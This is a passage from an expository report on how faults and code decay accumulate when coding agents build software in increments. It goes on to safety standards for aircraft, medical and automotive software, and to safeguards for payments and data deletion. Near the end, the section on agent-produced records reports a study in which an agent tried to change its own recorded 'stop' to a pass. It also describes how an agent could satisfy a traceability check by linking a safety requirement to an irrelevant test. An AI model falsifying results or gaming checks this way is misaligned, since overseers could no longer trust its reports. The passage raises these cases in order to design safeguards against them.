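| **2** | 91.9% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| **3 or more** | 78.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% |

Part of this pattern arises because difficult requests tend to occur together. To account for that, the researchers gave agents the same requests on the developers' correct code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code with an unreported fault. They eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had started to fail, depending on the model.

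Newer models do better. Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. For the same amount of work, a lower fault rate means proportionally fewer faults. But if the rate falls to a quarter and the client responds by delegating twice as much work, the number of faults falls only by half.

### Inherited faults and untidy code

Agents might struggle with their own earlier work because it is wrong or because it is badly organised. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They ran 1,996 later tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agent's own. Agents completed the new task without breaking earlier functionality in 33.6% of cases on the developers' code and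 19.6% on their own.

In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code failed some earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Where the agent's code did pass all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also found that agents did only about one point worse on their own verified code than on human code. These results suggest that if a client checks every increment, the code itself causes little trouble for the next agent.

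Checking also works best before the next request. When agents in *BOBA* were told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Once a fault was repaired, later requests succeeded as often as on code that had never contained it. The repairs also caused some new faults, raising the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. But in a test with two models, wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points. An events manager who suspects that a refund is wrong should therefore tell the agent before asking for anything else.

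### A search tool in five checkpoints

Both of those studies used fairly short sequences of changes to existing projects. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from nothing, so they had to build on their own early designs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent received a new specification and its earlier code, but no tests and no record of the previous conversation.

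One problem asks for a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent can pass the first checkpoint by writing the Python rules directly into the search function, but it then needs another branch for each new language and kind of search. A separate part for each language would make the later changes easier, but the first specification doesn't mention other languages. In one solution, the main search function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained most of the program's decisions.

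Orlanski and colleagues call this concentration "erosion". They calculate it from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function:

**Weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)**

**Erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions**

For example, a function with a complexity of 30 and 100 lines weighs 300. Ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, weigh 200 in total. If the program contains nothing else, its erosion is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.6. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

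Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human-led projects, but much more slowly. The agents' average cost per checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 from the start to the end of a problem. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The tests from earlier checkpoints still applied, so one early mistake could make every later checkpoint fail. When only the new requirements counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

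Asking for better code helped at the start. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of passed checkpoints also fell, to 9.2%. With most models, the code started out better but still decayed at about the same rate. Newer models have changed the main result little. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of checkpoints with erosion of 0.56, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 14.3% with erosion of 0.70.

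It is less clear that erosion causes failures. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and success at the next checkpoint, and only a weak one between erosion and the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted cost much better (0.50), so at least part of the 2.2-fold increase may reflect larger programs.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this by preventing the decay. After every change, a measuring tool showed the agent which of the functions it had just edited were too complex. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the average erosion of four newer models stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. With only a general reminder to write readable code, it ended between 0.05 and 0.70. Agents achieved part of the reduction by splitting long functions, which lowers the score without removing branches, but three of the models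 also wrote code with 14% to 21% fewer branches.

The tidier programs were not detectably more correct. Programs written with the reminder alone passed 67% to 78% of the final hidden tests, depending on the model, and the complexity reports did not clearly change this. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help more in programs far larger than these. For now, a client can have untidy code corrected automatically but still needs to check whether the refunds are right.

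### Rebuilding from the specification

A defender of the cheap-rework argument can reply that none of this decay has to last, because the client can discard code that becomes too tangled or faulty and have an agent rebuild it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) treats the specification as the lasting product and the code as disposable. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, calls this regeneration and agrees that it could remove much of the structural damage. But he found no published example showing that repeated regeneration is reliably safe or cheaper than maintenance.

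Regenerating the tool works only if the specification contains everything the client has learned. After months of iteration, the refund tool handles festivals, gift vouchers and two employees opening the same booking, and some of those rules may exist only in the code. A new tool built from the original seven words would lack them all. The client can avoid this by writing down every rule as it comes up, so regeneration is a reason to start with a loose specification only if the client later makes it thorough.

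The client may not know about some of the rules. For example, a regenerated refund tool could lose retries that were never requested. In Treude's version of that example, someone added the retries after an incident, and nobody documented or tested them. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* acknowledges that a mistake in the specification, by contrast, returns in every new version.

Good records can be longer than the code. Treude describes an experiment by Thomas Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records that made this possible, including the evaluation code, took up 805 lines. The module was a small part of the library, and the rest of it stayed the same.

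Rebuilding the code also introduces new faults. In the accumulation model, rebuilding all 1,000 increments with the same fault rate and checks would again leave 20 faults, probably in different places. The client gains if the agent designs better when it knows every requirement, or if tests now cover the past faults. But if a person had to spend 30 minutes rechecking each increment, that would take 500 hours.

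Some of what surrounds the code, such as stored data, cannot be regenerated. Even if the new refund tool uses "refunded" correctly, the database still contains months of bookings that the old tool marked "refunded" too early, and someone has to correct them from the bank's records.

The staff may also keep the workarounds they developed for the old tool, and Boehm found such habits extremely hard to change. Other software may depend on details missing from the specification. For example, the accountant's program may need the monthly report's columns in a certain order, and a partner's website may resend a request whenever the refund tool takes more than five seconds to answer. A slower replacement could then receive many requests twice.

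Repairing the structure of the existing code may be the better choice. Treude cites an informal experiment in which reorganising a 17,000-line file written by an agent cut by 83% the text another agent had to process to make the same later change. The ticket seller could regenerate the layout of the monthly report whenever it becomes awkward to change, because the layout stores no data and anyone can compare the old and new versions. Records and other systems depend on the code that sends payments, so the seller should usually keep that code and repair each fault before asking for the next increment.

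## Traceable requirements in safety-critical software

The sixth premise of the cheap-rework argument is that a faulty version does no lasting harm before someone catches it. A ticket seller can replace a faulty refund tool with an earlier version, but in aircraft, medical devices and cars a single fault can kill. If an infusion pump has already given a patient too much morphine, replacing its software doesn't help that patient. Developers therefore have to produce evidence that such software is safe before anyone depends on it.

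The main standards for that evidence are DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for cars. They leave considerable room for iteration, despite their reputation for enforcing the waterfall model.

### Levels of harm and kinds of evidence

All three standards grade software by the harm a failure could do, much like Boehm and Turner's criticality axis.

| Standard | Strictest level | Least strict level | Basis |
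|---|---|---|---|
| **DO-178C** | A: catastrophic failure | E: no effect on safety | Effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers |
| **IEC 62304** | C: death or serious injury | A: no injury | Possible injury |
| **ISO 26262** | D | A | Severity, exposure to the situation, and the driver's ability to control it |

DO-178C requires more work at higher levels, with 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the requirements are consistent with one another. According to the FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the guidance pairs these objectives with activities that can meet them and descriptions of the evidence. The circular recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way, but not the only way, to satisfy the US aviation regulator.

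At Level A, developers must meet 30 of the objectives "with independence", compared with two at Level D. For verification, independence means that someone other than the item's developer, or sometimes a tool, checks the item.

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer choosing a safety class for its software must assume that the software will fail. It therefore cannot justify a lower class by arguing that its coding agent rarely makes mistakes. It can take account of protection outside the software, such as a valve that limits the flow of a drug.

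The standards also require traceability, which means recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests for it. Engineers can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody has built or tested, and backward to find code that no requirement calls for, such as the rule an agent invented for silently dropping duplicate refund requests.

### One requirement for an infusion pump

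Suppose a control fault could run a pump's motor at full speed, delivering 1,200 ml an hour. Clinicians decide that the patient can safely receive at most 1.5 ml more than prescribed. The pump then has this long to stop:

**1.5 ml ÷ 1,200 ml per hour = 4.5 seconds**

The team sets the limit at four seconds to leave a margin. In this invented example, the records might read:

| Link | Record |
|---|---|
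| **Hazard H-4** | Patient receives too much morphine |
| **Cause** | Control fault runs the motor at full speed |
| **Requirement R-17** | Software stops the motor within 4 seconds of the start of excess flow |
| **Design D-9** | A separate flow monitor can cut the motor's power |
| **Code** | The monitor's stop function |
| **Test T-52** | Tester sets 5 ml an hour and simulates a flow of 1,200 |
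| **Result** | Version 2.3 stopped after 3.1 seconds; signed by a tester who did not write the code |

Suppose the manufacturer later fits a faster motor that can deliver 2,000 ml an hour. In four seconds it would deliver about 2.2 ml, more than the clinicians allowed. Test T-52 still passes because the pump still stops within four seconds, and every link looks intact, as in Eisele's case of the changed shopping-cart policy. Someone has to follow the links back from the motor to the hazard and see that four seconds is now too long. When a developer modifies approved aircraft software, the FAA circular calls for a change impact analysis to establish how far the change reaches and what the developer has to verify again.

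Records can also become outdated as the product changes. In an example from MEDTEQ's *IEC 62304 Software Development Life Cycle*, testers checked a feature in version 1.0.1.3, but the manufacturer sold version 1.0.1.4, which added a second feature. If the new feature interferes with the old one, the earlier test provides little information about the device on sale. MEDTEQ objects that IEC 62304 requires no record of who decided not to repeat the test. Agents that deliver dozens of increments a day would make such decisions far more frequent.

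### A correct program for a dangerous requirement

The pump's records are useful only if someone identified the hazard. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, set out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that the guidance is about correctness, and that it leads to safe software only because a separate safety process determines what the software must do and how dangerous its failure would be. If that process produces bad requirements, a developer can follow DO-178C and implement them correctly.

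During design, developers often add requirements that do not come directly from the system's requirements. DO-178C calls these derived requirements and has developers send them to the safety process for assessment. For example, a programmer might have the flow monitor ignore readings for its first ten seconds because the sensor is noisy when it starts. This would make the software more stable but leave the patient unprotected for longer than the 4.5 seconds available.

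Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve communities where developers write their own requirements. The same problem arises when a client lets an agent draft the specification, build from it and test the result. Complete links between the specification, code and tests would not show that the agent had understood the safety risks.

### Whether the standards require a sequence

DO-178C does not prescribe a life cycle. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1051 Alternative Development Approaches* (2020) explains that the standard's objectives appear in a waterfall-like order only because that was a reasonable way to list them. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, and its papers are educational, not official policy. But the FAA circular, which calls for developers to meet the objectives, does not prescribe a sequence of phases either.

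The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024) allows a team to start informally and develop its requirements as it builds and tries the software. But the team needs an approved baseline before a review or test can count towards certification, as contractors did under DOD-STD-2167. Tests run before the requirements were approved would not count, even if the team had complete records by release. The team must also define the conditions for moving from one activity to the next.

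Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* quotes the introduction to IEC 62304, a medical software standard that "does not prescribe a specific life cycle model". The manufacturer chooses a model and fits the required activities into it. However, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, points out that the order of the chapters and a diagram can easily suggest to readers that planning comes first, then requirements, then architecture.

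ISO 26262 uses as its reference the V-model, which pairs each level of specification with a level of testing, so that system tests check the system requirements and unit tests check the detailed design. The 2018 edition of the standard's software part accepts agile methods if they do not omit safety activities.

None of the three standards has a finished new edition. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists the 2011 text as the current version. The 2006 text of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment, remains in force. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had worked through almost 1,500 comments and was about to issue a second committee draft, and that the new edition might be published in 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels. ISO's status page for *Road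 vehicles* shows that the third edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft in March 2026.

### Agile work on medical devices

The most detailed agile guidance for medical software is TIR45, a technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. It first appeared in 2012, and the current edition dates from 2023. According to the Johner Institute, it divides the work into four layers.

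| Layer | Usual length | Result | Main activities besides planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** | Months to a year or more | Finished device | High-level requirements, coarse architecture |
| **Release** | One to several months | Device or version for internal testing | Integration and system tests |
| **Increment** | One to four weeks | Set of functions | Integration and system tests |
| **Story** | One to a few days | One function or part of one | Detailed requirements, design, code, tests |

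In the pump project, the team would settle the overdose hazard, requirement R-17 and the separate flow monitor in the project layer. A screen that shows past alarms could be a story. The story's description and acceptance criteria would count as a design input, and its code and test results as design outputs. The team would therefore produce inputs and outputs in many small pairs and review them at the end of increments and releases. Its development plan would state which of these reviews are formal.

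TIR45 treats the ability to change software quickly as a challenge, because developers may be tempted to make changes without proper control. The Johner Institute notes that TIR45 does not list adapting to constantly changing customer requirements among the advantages of agile work. The institute also warns against using iteration to find out what users and other stakeholders need. In its experience, when teams leave detailed requirements too late, developers decide them without enough help from usability specialists, which leads to poor user interfaces and unnecessary rework.

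That warning is too strong as a general rule, because a nurse can try a prototype of the pump's screens without a patient connected. The institute's complaint is more convincing for user stories that developers write alone.

It also reports that manufacturers struggle when an auditor asks to see all the current requirements together, because they have spread the requirements over many stories. OpenSpec's permanent specifications could help with this. Agents could also cut the time to complete a story from days to minutes, but clinical judgements, such as how much extra morphine a patient can tolerate, would take as long as before, so the project layer would take up a larger share of the schedule.

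### SafeScrum and QUMAS

Scrum is an agile method in which a team works through a prioritised list, called a backlog, in short fixed periods called sprints. *SafeScrum* (Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust, 2018) adapts Scrum to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Only the software development follows Scrum. Hazard analysis and the system's safety requirements come before the sprints, and final validation comes after them.

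SafeScrum keeps safety requirements and ordinary functions in separate backlogs and records which items affect each other. The safety backlog usually changes much less than the other. If a hospital asks for a different alarm sound, the team can see that the request affects a safety requirement and analyse the consequences before a sprint begins. A new colour for the battery symbol might not need this analysis.

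*Scaling agile methods to regulated environments* (Fitzgerald et al., 2013) is a case study of QUMAS, an Irish firm that used Scrum under regulation. QUMAS sold software that helped life-science companies manage their compliance documents. It had adapted Scrum so that quality assurance staff checked each sprint for compliance instead of leaving the whole audit to the end. The paper calls this "continuous compliance". Tools also linked requirements to code and tests as the work went on, which the paper calls "living traceability".

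The case shows that a regulated company can keep its records up to date while it iterates. It is weaker evidence about pumps or aircraft, because QUMAS's software managed documents and did not control a machine that could directly injure someone. Fitzgerald and colleagues studied only this company and had no comparison group.

Agents would give the quality assurance staff more to review. If agents deliver 60 increments per working day, a three-week sprint contains 900 of them. The staff could still use a computer to check whether each increment had a linked requirement and a test result, but judging whether the tests were adequate would take much longer.

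### Agents that produce the records

Agents remove much of the effort of traceability because they can number requirements, link them to code, write up test results and update everything after a change. But if a client checks only that every requirement has a link and a passing test, an agent can pass that check by linking R-17 to a test of whether the alarm symbol appears, but not whether the motor stops.

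DO-178C offers only partial protection against this. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard's reasoning depends on accurate records, but it does not require developers to demonstrate every quality those records should have. For example, no specific objective requires proof that the requirements are complete. Human developers can produce misleading records too, but an agent can fill in thousands of entries in minutes. In Abdo and Brom's study, an agent tried to change its own recorded "stop" to a pass.

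The client can first have a person read each link that leads from a hazard. For R-17, a tester could also disable the stop function in a copy of the software and confirm that T-52 fails. The recorded result should come directly from the test equipment, which the building agent cannot edit.

The recognised aviation guidance has no separate rule for code written by AI agents, because the FAA circular (2017) and DO-178C (2011) predate them. The general rules on software tools apply instead. According to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C's criteria distinguish tools that could insert an error into airborne software from tools that could only fail to detect one. A developer who wants to skip or reduce a required activity because of what a tool does must qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it can replace the activity with equal confidence.

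A coding agent would be of the first kind. Qualifying one for Level A would probably be very difficult, because a general-purpose language model can give different answers to the same request and nobody can trace its behaviour to a set of requirements. It is more practical to put the agent's code through the same verification as a person's. An AI reviewer that replaced the human verifier would also need to be qualified, so using a second agent is not an easy way to achieve independence.

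### What Agile V demonstrated

*Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a framework meant to combine fast agent work with the records auditors expect. One agent turns a person's request into numbered requirements, and a second checks whether they are feasible. After a person approves the requirements, a third agent builds the software while a fourth writes tests using only the requirements, not the code. A fifth agent runs the tests, a sixth compiles the records, and a person gives final approval.

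They tested the framework on one project, a system for testing electronic devices with a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. The project went through two cycles.

| | Result |
|---|---:|
| **Requirements** | 8 |
| **Lines of code** | About 500 |
| **Automated tests after the second cycle** | 54 |
| **Human prompts per cycle** | 6 |
| **Problems found in the second cycle** | 10, six of them major |

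The software passed every requirement-level test in the first cycle, but those tests did not cover invalid inputs. The second cycle began with an upgrade to the framework rather than a user request. The agents rewrote part of the code and added tests. The testing agent then found ten problems, including outdated references and missing input checks. The agents fixed them, and all 54 tests passed.

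Koch and Wellbrock showed that agents can produce requirements, a traceability matrix, test logs, a risk register and other records alongside a small program. No outside auditor examined the records, so the study does not show that they would satisfy one. The testing agent could not see the code, but Koch and Wellbrock did not run a version in which it could, so it is unclear whether this separation explains why it found the problems. They also evaluated their own framework and did not plant faults to see whether the tests would catch them.

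The reported cost saving, a factor of about 25, counts only one of the project's two cycles. It compares about $600 for one cycle with $15,600 for a conventional team. The two cycles together cost about $1,200, which reduces the factor to 13. The $15,600 is an estimate from a cost model, and no conventional team built the system. In both cycles almost all the cost was the engineer's time, while the AI computing cost a few dollars.

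Koch (2026), in *Agentic Agile-V*, extends the framework but does not test it. Koch proposes that people use conversation to discover what they want, then write a short brief and have someone review it before an agent builds anything. The proposal also matches the evidence to the risk:

| Level | Example | Evidence | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0** | Throwaway prototype | Quick trial, without access to live systems | Optional review |
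| **R1** | Small, non-critical change | Targeted tests and a summary of changes | Normal review |
| **R2** | New feature in live software | Regression tests, security checks, a way to undo the change | Mandatory approval |
| **R3** | Payments, medical devices | Traceable requirements, independent tests, audit record | Explicit sign-off |

Koch leaves open whether written briefs improve agents' work and whether independent test-writing agents reduce the number of faults that reach users. Until someone tests this, the levels work best as a checklist.

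### Payments and deleted data

Koch places payments at the same level as medical devices. A wrong refund rarely injures anyone, but the client may be unable to get the money back. The pump calculation applies to it as well:

**Time to stop = tolerable loss ÷ rate of loss**

Suppose a faulty refund tool sends 200 wrong payments an hour, averaging $80 each, and the ticket seller can afford to lose $4,000. The tool loses $16,000 an hour, so someone has to stop it within 15 minutes. An events manager who checks the payments once a day would catch the fault far too late, no matter how quickly an agent could then repair the code.

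The seller could instead ask the bank to block refunds above $4,000 a day. Like the pump's separate flow monitor, this limit works even if the main software is wrong. It has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it, since a limit in the refund tool's own code could disappear in the next rewrite.

An agent can delete a year of bookings in seconds, so there may be no time to stop it. The client needs a backup that the agent cannot reach, and someone should test restoring data from it before the agent gets permission to delete anything. The tool could also hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, so that the client can undo a deletion during that time.

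Only the parts of a request that involve such acts need this much preparation:

| Act | Settle before the first live use | Can change through iteration |
|---|---|---|
| **Send a refund** | Rule on double refunds, approval limit, daily limit at the bank | Screens, order of the list, monthly report |
| **Delete customer records** | Who may delete them, what the law requires the seller to keep, a tested backup | Search and filters |
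| **Email every ticket holder** | Who approves the message and the list of recipients | Layout and draft wording |

The rules in the middle column can still change. But, as with the pump's four-second limit, someone first has to find out what depends on them, and the new version has to pass its tests before it handles real money or data.
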